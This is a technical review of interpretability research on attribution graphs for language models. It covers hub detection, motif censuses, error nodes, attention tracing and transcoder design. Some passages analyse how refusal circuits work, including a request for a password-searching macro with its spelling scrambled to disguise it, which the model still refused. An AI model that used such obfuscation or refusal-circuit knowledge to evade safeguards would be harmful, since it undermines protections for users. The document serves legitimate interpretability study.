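*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), the largest study to measure degree in attribution graphs, uses degree to detect reasoning mistakes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues collected about 290,000 reasoning steps that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote while solving arithmetic, Boolean logic and school maths problems. They labelled each step as correct or incorrect and traced it with per-layer transcoders of 131,072 features each.

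To look for hubs, they calculated the mean and maximum degree and betweenness of the nodes in each pruned graph. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. A classifier then used these and many other measurements to predict whether the step was wrong.

On arithmetic, the classifier ranked a random incorrect step above a random correct one 92.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The researchers then removed one group of measurements at a time:

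| Measurements used on arithmetic steps | Incorrect step ranked above correct step |
|---|---|
| All | 92.5% |
| All except graph structure | 90.9% |
| All except overall size and output confidence | 89.6% |
| All except node influence and activation | 88.3% |

Degree and betweenness belong to the graph-structure group, whose removal made the least difference. That group also includes edge weights, density and path lengths, so hubs alone could contribute even less. But the groups overlap. A graph with one dominant node would also have unusual influence statistics, and the classifier could get the same information from those.

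Some of the information in degree may reflect density rather than hubs. Density, the fraction of possible edges that are present, differed between correct and incorrect steps. Among graphs of the same size, denser ones have a higher average degree, even if all nodes within each graph have the same number of edges.

The patterns also depended on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on the school maths problems, compared with 70% for one trained on those problems. If hubs contribute to the signal, they seem to do so differently across tasks.

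Zhao and colleagues don't report the degrees of individual features or compare nodes with others in the same layer. A maximum degree doesn't identify the feature that has it, so two graphs could have the same maximum but different features with that degree. The researchers also capped tracing at 4,096 feature nodes. With up to 128 active features per token in each of 32 layers, that would cover only about 1% of the active features in a context of 100 tokens.

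### A census of feedforward loops

Hubs might also show up in a graph's motifs. One motif is the feedforward loop, in which node A affects node C both directly and through node B. The Dallas graph contains this motif, since the "Dallas" features affect "Austin" both directly and through "Texas".

An exploratory census of 99 graphs on Neuronpedia counted every possible pattern of edges among three nodes. The evidence is weak because the census comes from a forum post that an automated filter rejected for being written with a language model. The code for the census is public, so others could repeat the analysis.

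For each graph, the census generated 1,000 random graphs in which every node kept its original in-degree and out-degree. It then expressed the difference as a Z-score:

$$Z = \frac{\text{count in the real graph} - \text{average count in the random graphs}}{\text{standard deviation in the random graphs}}$$

In all 99 cases, feedforward loops were more common in the real graph than in its random versions, with an average Z-score of 25.7. This comparison can't show that hubs are unusual, because the random versions have the same hubs. For example, a node with 200 incoming edges in the real graph also has 200 in every random version.

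The Z-score itself is also doubtful. According to the post, edges in the random graphs ran only from earlier layers to later ones, as in real attribution graphs, which would make two-way connections impossible in both. But the post also reports that several patterns with two-way connections were much rarer than expected, with average Z-scores of −15 to −17. At least some of the random graphs must therefore have contained two-way connections, which breaks the rule.

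Comparing a forward-only graph with one whose edges have random directions would inflate the score for feedforward loops. When one-way edges join three nodes in a triangle, their directions can combine in eight ways, six of which make a feedforward loop and two a cycle. In a forward-only graph, every triangle is a feedforward loop, so edge direction alone makes these loops a third more common than they would be with random directions.

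The post also describes two individual features as hubs. In a graph of the Dallas prompt, a "say a capital" feature is the target of five feedforward loops. In a graph of a refusal to explain how to make a bomb, a late feature for the Assistant's response to unpleasant content receives input from several other refusal features. Both roles are plausible, but late features have many possible sources, and the post doesn't compare these two with others in their layers.

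Five loops is also a small number. The refusal graph has 69 nodes and 876 edges, or about 13 incoming edges per node. Those 13 inputs form 78 pairs, and about 37% of all possible node pairs in the graph are connected, so an average node would be the target of about 29 loops by chance. The count of five for "say a capital" may include only the strongest loops.

The census condensed each graph's Z-scores into a profile and compared profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same shape:

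| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| CLT and PLT graphs of Claude Haiku, 21 matched prompts | 0.981 |
| Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B on one prompt | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| The same graph at different edge-pruning thresholds | 0.84 to 0.99 |

CLT and PLT graphs have highly similar profiles, but they may not have the same hubs. Ten of the profile's 16 patterns contain a cycle or a two-way connection, which no attribution graph can have. Every graph has a count of zero for these ten, which makes any two profiles look alike. The similarities also suggest that changing the pruning threshold can alter a profile as much as changing the model.

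### The first token as a common source

One token may have strong outgoing connections on almost any prompt, regardless of its meaning. The evidence comes from a different kind of attribution graph, which uses no transcoders. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied why models choose an incorrect token over a correct one. They traced back from the difference between the two logits:

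$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{incorrect token}) - \ell(\text{correct token})$$

Each node in their graphs is the model's entire internal state at one layer and position, and the edges come from rules that pass a relevance score backwards through the network. The graphs can therefore show which positions matter but not which features.

They collected 57 failures by Qwen3-0.6B on tests of instruction following, coding and maths. For 23 of these, the prompt tokens alone didn't explain the mistake, so the researchers also analysed the graphs. At each layer $l$, they divided the relevance of the final position into three parts:

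$$R^{(l)} = \mathrm{SB}^{(l)} + \mathrm{BOS}^{(l)} + \mathrm{OC}^{(l)}$$

BOS is the contribution of the first token in the prompt, OC is the contribution of the other tokens, and SB, or "self bias", is whatever the incoming edges don't account for. BOS averaged about 15% of the size of OC and SB combined in the early layers and 27% to 36% in the late layers. SB fell from about 73% of OC and SB combined in the early layers to about half in the middle and late layers.

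Language models often direct a lot of attention to the first token even when it carries no useful information, a pattern known as an attention sink. The first token also has more possible targets than any other, because every later position can receive information from it. It could therefore rank as a hub on nearly every prompt without helping to explain how the model reached a particular answer. Its role may be smaller in larger models. On one maths problem, the size of its average contribution fell from 0.145 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.041 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

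Transcoder graphs may not show this hub in the same way, because researchers often treat the first token differently. Zhao and colleagues, for example, left beginning-of-sequence tokens out of their transcoders' training data because including them made training less stable.

Tan and colleagues also measured how unevenly attribution is spread over a prompt's tokens. On 60 failures, the top ten ordinary tokens carried an average of 52% of the total attribution. This result, like the concentrated graphs that Palit and colleagues describe, shows that a few nodes can dominate one prompt, but not that the same nodes dominate others.

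### Merging graphs from many prompts

A more direct way to look for persistent hubs is to combine graphs from different prompts. In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) did this for five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on six sets of maths, logic and science questions. They traced each answer with per-layer transcoders, but the nodes in the merged graph are tokens at particular layers, such as "the" at layer 20. Each edge's weight in the merged graph is the sum of its weights in the individual graphs.

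Spaces, full stops and the word "the" consistently had some of the highest in-degrees in all the models. Some differences depended on the questions. For example, full stops were more prominent than commas in one set of logic problems.

Merging graphs makes common tokens look like hubs. Suppose "the" at layer 20 has five inputs in each of 100 graphs, all of them different. Its in-degree in the merged graph is 500. If "Dallas" at layer 20 appears in only one graph and has 40 inputs there, its merged in-degree is 40, although it has eight times as many inputs per graph as "the". Averaging in-degree over only the graphs that contain the token would remove this effect.

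The merged graph also can't show whether any feature is a hub. The node for "the" at layer 20 combines every feature active on that word, and these could differ each time the word appears. A full stop at the end of a sum may activate different features from one at the end of a biology question.

### Weights that stay the same across prompts

Edges change from prompt to prompt, but part of each edge comes from a fixed weight between two features. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes by which a source $s$ can affect a target $t$: directly through the residual stream at one position, through attention, or through other features. The strength of the direct route depends on the virtual weight:

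$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t} \right\rangle$$

The terms are the same as in the edge formula, but without the matrix $J$, which excludes the routes through attention. The angle brackets mean the inner product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Multiplying $V_{st}$ by the source's activation on a prompt gives the direct part of the edge on that prompt.

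A feature can have large virtual weights to many others without being a hub in the model as a whole, because some of those weights may be due to interference. All features share the residual stream, so two of them can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights for a "say a game name" feature were to features with no clear connection to games.

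Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem with 1,000 features from addition graphs and about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text. Some of these pairs might be active together in other text, but counting large virtual weights would clearly give many features connections that are rarely or never active.

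### Weighting by co-activation

To reduce interference, the researchers multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. For a source $i$ and a target $j$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in a large body of text, and $\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is similar to the average edge over many attribution graphs, counting only direct effects at a single position.

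Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Ranking the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA removed many of the unrelated features and left many more that made sense.

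Both measures favour sources that are active often. Suppose a target is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength. A generic source is active on half of all tokens, whether or not the target is active. A specific source is active only when the target is, and on just 5% of those tokens, but its virtual weight is five times the generic source's.

| | Generic source | Specific source |
|---|---|---|
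| Active when the target is active | 50% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Activation when active | 4 | 4 |
| Virtual weight | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ERA | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| TWERA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The generic source comes out ahead on both measures, although its activity is unrelated to the target's. More generally, if a source is active independently of its targets, $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]/\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ is simply the source's average activation. Its total outgoing TWERA is then

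$$\sum_j \left|V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}\right| = \mathbb{E}[a_i] \sum_j |V_{ij}|$$

A feature that is active twice as often, at the same strength, has twice the total even if its virtual weights are identical. This is reasonable for measuring how much a feature contributes over a large body of text, but as a test for hubs, it mixes up how well connected a feature is with how often it is active. A fairer test would compare features in the same layer with similar average activations.

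As another sign of this problem, Ameisen and colleagues note that many connections with extremely small virtual weights have large TWERA values, so the adjustment does more than filter out interference. The adjustment also handles suppression badly. If one feature always switches another off completely, the two are never active together, so both ERA and TWERA are zero. A "known answer" feature that suppresses a whole group of "can't answer" features could therefore be an important hub but show no connection to them on either measure.

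### Features that collect many inputs

Restricting the analysis to one task avoids much of the interference without using co-activation. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten of them. For the 18-layer model, their published graph of virtual weights covers 2,931 features. Most of the connections make sense given the numbers each feature responds to.

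In this graph, features that promote numbers ending in 5 are clear examples of features that collect many inputs. They receive input from "lookup table" features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs of final digits. Because virtual weights are fixed, these connections aren't specific to one sum.

Features that represent the last digit of a sum may not stand out from one another. Ignoring order, five pairs of digits have a sum ending in 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, and 7 and 8), and six have a sum ending in 4. If the model had one lookup feature for each pair, the structure of addition would give every last-digit feature five or six inputs. In practice, the dictionary may have several features for some pairs and none for others, which would create differences that have more to do with the transcoder than with arithmetic.

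The other clear case comes from research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses dangerous requests. Lindsey and colleagues studied general "harmful request" features, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the global inputs to these features as a variety of features for specific categories of harm. This is closer to what people usually mean by a hub, because a single kind of feature combines information from many subjects. However, the description is qualitative, and to show that these features are unusual, researchers would need to compare their inputs with those of other general features in the same layers, such as features for sports or countries, which may also receive input from many specific features.

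A feature like this could be a hub in the model's fixed weights without being a hub in any single attribution graph. Suppose 50 features for different kinds of harm feed into one "harmful request" feature, and a typical dangerous prompt activates two of them. The "harmful request" feature would then have only two of those 50 incoming edges in a typical graph. To find the other 48, researchers would have to trace prompts about other kinds of harm and count the distinct inputs across all the graphs.

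## What do error nodes and frozen attention hide?

A model's attribution graphs can omit a hub or recurring feature that the model relies on. Error nodes stand in for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and freezing attention removes one of the ways features affect each other. The graphs also leave out suppressed features, because an inactive feature has no node. All three limitations can change which nodes look well connected.

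### An exact match with part of the computation missing

The local replacement model matches the original exactly, however poor the transcoder is, because the error nodes correct any error in the transcoder's reconstruction. Even with an empty dictionary, the two models would match, because the error nodes would contain the whole output of every MLP.

Without the error nodes, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest CLT for the 18-layer model with no corrections, and its top token agreed with the original model's on 50% of prompts, excluding easy cases where the original model was more than 80% confident.

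Error nodes have no incoming edges because researchers calculate each error once, from the original model's run on the prompt, and add it back as a fixed vector. In the original model, the part of the MLP output that an error node represents depended on earlier layers, but the graph doesn't show how.

The missing part is substantial. The largest CLTs had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures are averages over layers, and some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. With ten active features in every layer, the CLT left 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Their method lets the CLT use more of its active features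 where reconstruction is hardest, but it reduced the unexplained variance in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

The dictionary misses the most in the middle layers, which makes recurring features harder to find. These layers tend to have the most abstract features, which are good candidates for appearing on many different prompts.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that traces back to the prompt without meeting an error node. In terms of the influence matrix $B$, with $t$ as the output node,

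$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} B_{tu}$$

In the earlier example with features G and S, the embedding had an influence of 0.65 and the error node 0.35, so the replacement score is 0.65.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If $f_v$ is the fraction of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from errors, and $b_v$ is the node's influence, counting the output node as 1, then

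$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v b_v f_v}{\sum_v b_v}$$

The sum covers only nodes with inputs. In the example, the fractions are 0.8 for the output, 0.9 for G and 0.75 for S. The score is therefore (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75) / 1.9, or 0.82. Errors supply less than a fifth of the average input, but more than a third of the output traces back to them because a path can reach an error node at any step.

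It follows from the two definitions that

$$\frac{1-\text{replacement}}{1-\text{completeness}} = \text{average number of steps in a backward walk}$$

This helps explain why PLT graphs have much lower replacement scores than CLT graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared dictionaries of 10 million features for the 18-layer model, using the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The PLT graph had a similar completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. The formula gives about two steps for the CLT and nearly three for the PLT. If the PLT's paths had been as short as the CLT's, its replacement score would have been about 0.57. Most of the gap therefore comes from longer paths, and only a little from larger errors at each step.

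Scores are also available for open models. Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of training a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 100 prompts with non-trivial answers. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, one prompt | CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 18-layer model, one prompt | PLT | 0.37 | 0.78 |
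| Qwen3-8B-Base | Four CLTs | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because the prompts differ. Even the length of the text can affect the scores. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which traces whole conversations with a different kind of dictionary, both scores rose as conversations became longer.

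A graph can also have a high replacement score but be hard to read. In the Qwen comparison, the CLT with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token instead of 360. At the extreme, a graph that uses all the model's own MLP neurons as its units has no reconstruction error and a replacement score of 1.0, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out, but neurons are often hard to interpret.

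Scores with the same name sometimes measure different things. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, only the grouped features in a hand-grouped Neuronpedia diagram count as explained. Such a diagram can score low because a person left features out, even if the transcoder's errors are small.

### How errors change the shape of a graph

Suppose a model uses a well-connected component that the dictionary has no feature for. The component is active at three token positions, and the model repeats it in four layers. Its effects end up in 12 error nodes, each of which also contains everything else the transcoder missed at that layer and position. If the component affected 60 later features, the graph divides those connections among the 12 nodes and has no edges into the component, so the component no longer appears as a hub. Its presence rate would be zero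 even if the model used it on every prompt, because it has no dictionary index to count.

Errors also make features that are in the dictionary look less influential and less connected than they are. If S were missing from the example, an error node would supply its share of the output's input. G would lose its path through S, so its influence would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and its outgoing edges from two to one, even though G itself had not changed. The replacement score would drop from 0.65 to 0.36.

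Long chains are particularly vulnerable to missing features. If the dictionary had a 5% chance of missing any given feature, a chain of seven would be intact only 70% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking". The risk is lower with CLTs, whose graphs have shorter chains.

Error nodes can look like hubs because each one combines everything the transcoder missed at one layer and token position, so it can have strong edges to many unrelated features. The Qwen graphs have 360 feature nodes and 36 error nodes per token. With Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT, the scores imply that the average error node had about 30% more influence than the average feature node. A highly connected error node shows where the transcoder performed badly, but it may contain dozens of separate mechanisms. It makes sense to leave error nodes out of hub rankings and report them separately, as Zhao and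 colleagues do for influence in their study of reasoning mistakes.

### A refusal with no traceable cause

On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for an Office macro to search for passwords, with the spelling and capitalization scrambled to disguise the request. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active on the "Assistant:" tokens. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They aren't surprised that the CLT did badly, because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text.

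This kind of failure would distort a search for hubs in refusals. On a disguised request, much of the input to the general "harmful request" features could come from error nodes instead of features for specific kinds of harm. The general features would then appear to have few sources, and the specific ones would have low presence rates, even though the model still recognised the request as one to refuse. Publishing each graph's replacement score with its feature counts would at least show where this might have happened.

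### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs include the information that attention carries, so an edge can run from a feature at "Dallas" to one at "is". But they don't show why the model attended to "Dallas". If a feature affects the output by changing where the model attends, the graph has no edge for that effect.

A feature that acts mainly through attention patterns can look unimportant in an attribution graph. For example, in the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has very little influence on the answer, "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns.

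The problem is more serious when the answer depends mostly on attention. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku correctly answered B. The graph traces this answer to an active feature for tokens following "(b)", which doesn't explain why Haiku chose that option over the others. Further investigation found three "correct answer" features active on the right option, and interventions showed that they played a crucial role.

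Features like these could help decide the answer to every multiple-choice question and still be missing from most of the pruned graphs. Pruning ranks nodes by their influence through the graph's edges, which doesn't include their effects on attention. The usual intervention experiments wouldn't reveal the omission either, because Ameisen and colleagues normally freeze attention in those too.

### Tracing where the model attends

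Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method for filling this gap. A head's attention score depends on the residual streams at two positions, the one that receives information (the query, $q$) and the one that supplies it (the key, $k$):

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

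If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is mostly a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. A query feature $i$ and a key feature $j$, with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$, contribute

$$a_i\, a_j\, \left(v_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

For example, if the activations are 2 and 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge. This connects the explanation of a head's attention to the rest of the graph.

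That second calculation is impractical with transcoders. At each layer between two features, a signal can stay in the residual stream or pass through any head. With 16 heads per layer, five layers allow 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder at every layer. This dictionary re-expresses the residual stream itself instead of predicting MLP outputs, so edges span only one layer.

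On the multiple-choice question, the researchers found that certain heads tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Key-side "correct answer" features drive this attention. In another example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that information came from the earlier "Sally", while the new method showed that the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the input to these heads' attention scores, Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead.

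A third case shows that similar edges can have different causes. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from fairly similar features on "banana". Different attention heads carry this input, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. The same heads seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". So the mechanism that these unrelated prompts share may include a group of attention heads, which a count of shared features would miss.

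The method still leaves gaps:

- Positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why it attended to one position may require explaining why it ignored the others. The researchers can see negative contributions but have to search for the important ones by hand.
- They set aside the effect of word order. If a text mentioned two aunts, the model might need to attend to the more recent one, and the analysis doesn't cover how.
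- Error nodes still block some paths. On the multiple-choice question, they hid the inputs from other tokens that would explain how the "correct answer" features themselves arose.
- Edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may apply only to the exact prompt.

The new graphs also can't be added directly to a study of CLT features. The two use different dictionaries, so the feature indices don't match. Node degrees differ too, because edges in the new graphs span one layer while CLT edges can skip several. Kamath and colleagues tried alternatives that work alongside transcoders, but these accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the results.

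Neuronpedia now uses a method from the OpenMOSS team to offer graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains a model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than 40 in the ordinary model. A single edge in a standard graph can therefore combine contributions from dozens of heads.

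### Features that matter because they are off

Because the graph leaves out inactive features, a feature that suppresses another more strongly can look less connected. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 5 from dialogue features and −3 from "known answer" features. Its total is 2, so it is active and the graph shows the negative edge. If the suppression were −7, the total would be −2, the feature would be inactive, and the graph would contain neither its node nor the edge.

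Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. Finding such features is much harder when they don't know which ones to check, since almost all of the millions in the dictionary are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one of the two. They also suggest switching off active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones turn on. Switching off a hub that works by suppression should turn on many.

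### A change of priorities at Anthropic

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the past year from mainly trying to produce a full account of a model's mechanisms towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and a growing concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

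A tool for detecting one kind of misbehaviour can be useful even if it misses most of what a model is doing, but counting hubs requires a more complete graph, because each missing node or edge changes the count. Some other groups are still working on more complete graphs. Zhuo and colleagues, at ByteDance and two universities, released the weights of their Qwen CLT in November 2026, so anyone can now measure how connections are distributed in an 8-billion-parameter model and how much of the answer depends on error nodes.

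## How far does recurrence depend on the dictionary of features?

Whether a feature recurs can depend on the choice of dictionary. Two dictionaries trained on the same model can divide the same computation into a few broad features or many narrow ones. A low presence rate could therefore mean that the model works differently on each prompt, or only that the dictionary has a separate feature for each variant of the same computation.

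### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary has several narrow features in place of one broad one. For example, a small dictionary might have a single "capital city" feature, active on all 100 prompts about capitals. A larger dictionary might have separate features for European capitals, Asian capitals and US state capitals, active on 40, 35 and 25 of those prompts. The highest presence rate would fall from 100% to 40%, although the model hasn't changed.

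In the graph for the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found three near-duplicate features active on "Digital". The features respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but all three have positive edges to the same later nodes, because only the word's initial D matters on this prompt.

Absorption stops a broad feature from activating on some of the examples it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has a "US city" feature and a "Dallas" feature. Training penalises active features, so the penalty is lower if the "Dallas" feature writes the "US city" information itself than if both features are active. The "US city" feature then responds to Houston and Oakland but not to Dallas. It would be missing from the Dallas graph even if the model represents Dallas as a US city.

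Both effects lower presence rates without any change in the model, so recurrence measured by index is usually a lower bound on how much computation the model reuses. The exception is a feature that responds to several unrelated things, because its index can recur even when the model is performing different computations.

Using the largest available dictionary doesn't solve the problem. As Ameisen and colleagues scaled their CLTs from 300,000 features to 10 million or more, reconstruction improved and the features became easier to interpret. But when they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, larger dictionaries matched the direction of the original's response slightly worse and its size considerably worse.

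### A known mechanism, divided differently

The clearest comparison uses a task whose mechanism researchers already knew. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons in this model that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it, adjusting as the starting year changes.

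In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire traced the same task with a CLT of about 590,000 features. They picked the most influential features in the graph for 1711, then measured what each one promoted for about 100 other starting years. A feature has to be active to promote anything, so these measurements also put an upper limit on how often it could appear in the graphs for those prompts.

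| Feature | Starting years where it has an effect | Highest possible presence rate | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Nearly 100% | Late years, especially above 60 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | About 27% | Early years |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 9% | Years from 10 to about 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | About 1% | Years around 11 |

The feature that could recur most doesn't really compare the two years, since it promotes late years almost regardless of the starting year. Feature 461858 comes closer to comparing them, but only over a narrow range. Goodfire suspects that many similar features cover other ranges. If eleven features of that width divided the century between them, each would have a presence rate of about 9%, even if the model compared the two years in the same way every time.

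Some features had no clear counterpart among the known neurons. One promotes even years after odd starting years, but in ordinary text it responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". It could therefore recur across prompts that have nothing to do with dates.

The narrow features may be less narrow than they look. The texts that most activate feature 349410 include timestamps and forum posts with numbers other than 11. Goodfire chose every feature from a single prompt and suggests that combining scores from several prompts might isolate a cleaner circuit. Combining scores would favour features active on many of the prompts, so it would also make the circuit look more widely shared.

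### Merging repeated features

CLTs have the opposite effect on features that repeat across layers, because one CLT feature can replace a whole chain. Ameisen and colleagues measured the result as the average length of the paths from the prompt to the output, weighting each path by its strength. With $t$ as the output node and $e$ running over the embeddings, this amounts to

$$\text{average path length} = \frac{\sum_{n} n \sum_{e} (\bar{A}^{\,n})_{te}}{\sum_{n} \sum_{e} (\bar{A}^{\,n})_{te}}$$

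On an analogy prompt about capitals, the average was 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 10 million features and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) of the same total size.

Merging can also move a feature up the influence ranking. Suppose "Copenhagen" features in three layers of a PLT graph each have an influence of 0.1, all through direct edges to a "Denmark" feature, and an unrelated feature has an influence of 0.2. The unrelated feature ranks first, and pruning might remove all three "Copenhagen" features. A single CLT feature that replaces the three and keeps their edges has an influence of 0.3 and ranks first. A study using CLTs would then report "Copenhagen" as central to the graph, while one using PLTs might not report it.

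The CLT can also remove connections between different concepts. In the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features then reinforce each other through successive layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this back-and-forth, though it may happen in the original model.

### Does CLT training reward skipping steps?

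A CLT might also leave out a step that the model really takes, because of how training penalises active features. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty for feature $i$ is proportional to

$$\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert\, a_i\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant, $a_i$ is the feature's activation, and $W_{dec,i}$ is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with a vector of length 1 for each, the joined vector has a length of only $\sqrt{N}$. Writing to nine layers therefore counts as 3 inside the penalty, while nine features that each write to one layer would count as 9 in total. The tanh function increases the saving, because it never rises above 1 however many layers a feature writes to.

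Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one. The CLT needs an active feature for A either way. Letting that feature write an estimate of C directly may add less to the training loss than activating another feature for B. The graph would then show A leading to C, with no node for B.

Researchers on a one-week project tested this on a tiny network they built by hand. It takes four inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two differ. Four neurons in the first layer compare the pairs, and one neuron in the second layer combines the results. After training with enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs.

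The missing neuron is the closest thing this network has to a hub, since it receives input from all four other neurons. A PLT trained on the same network did have second-layer features, because its first-layer features cannot write to the second layer.

The same researchers then looked for signs of skipping in language models:

- **GPT-2 Small.** In their CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. PLTs trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer.
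- **Gemma-2-2B.** On several dozen prompts, nearly all of the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers of a public CLT. With PLTs, it built up steadily over all the layers.

Neither result proves that the CLTs skip steps, because merging repeated features would also shift contributions towards early layers, even if the CLTs captured every distinct step.

In a case study of the MIT licence, Gemma-2-2B correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The PLT graph contains features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another such verb. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, where the features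 that promote "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers.

The two graphs would lead to different conclusions about recurrence. In the PLT graph, the model uses general grammar features that should appear in many other graphs, along with some memorised corrections. In the CLT graph, the model appears to have simply memorised the licence. Nobody knows which graph is right, and the researchers accept that the PLT could be adding steps that the model doesn't take.

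One critic of their work argued that an unfaithful graph matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new kinds of input, and suggested trying inputs other than the 16 used in training. The researchers replied that two methods can agree on every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. This is a good reply where hub counts are concerned, because two methods with identical outputs can have completely different connections. Another critic thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers agreed that they need more cases.

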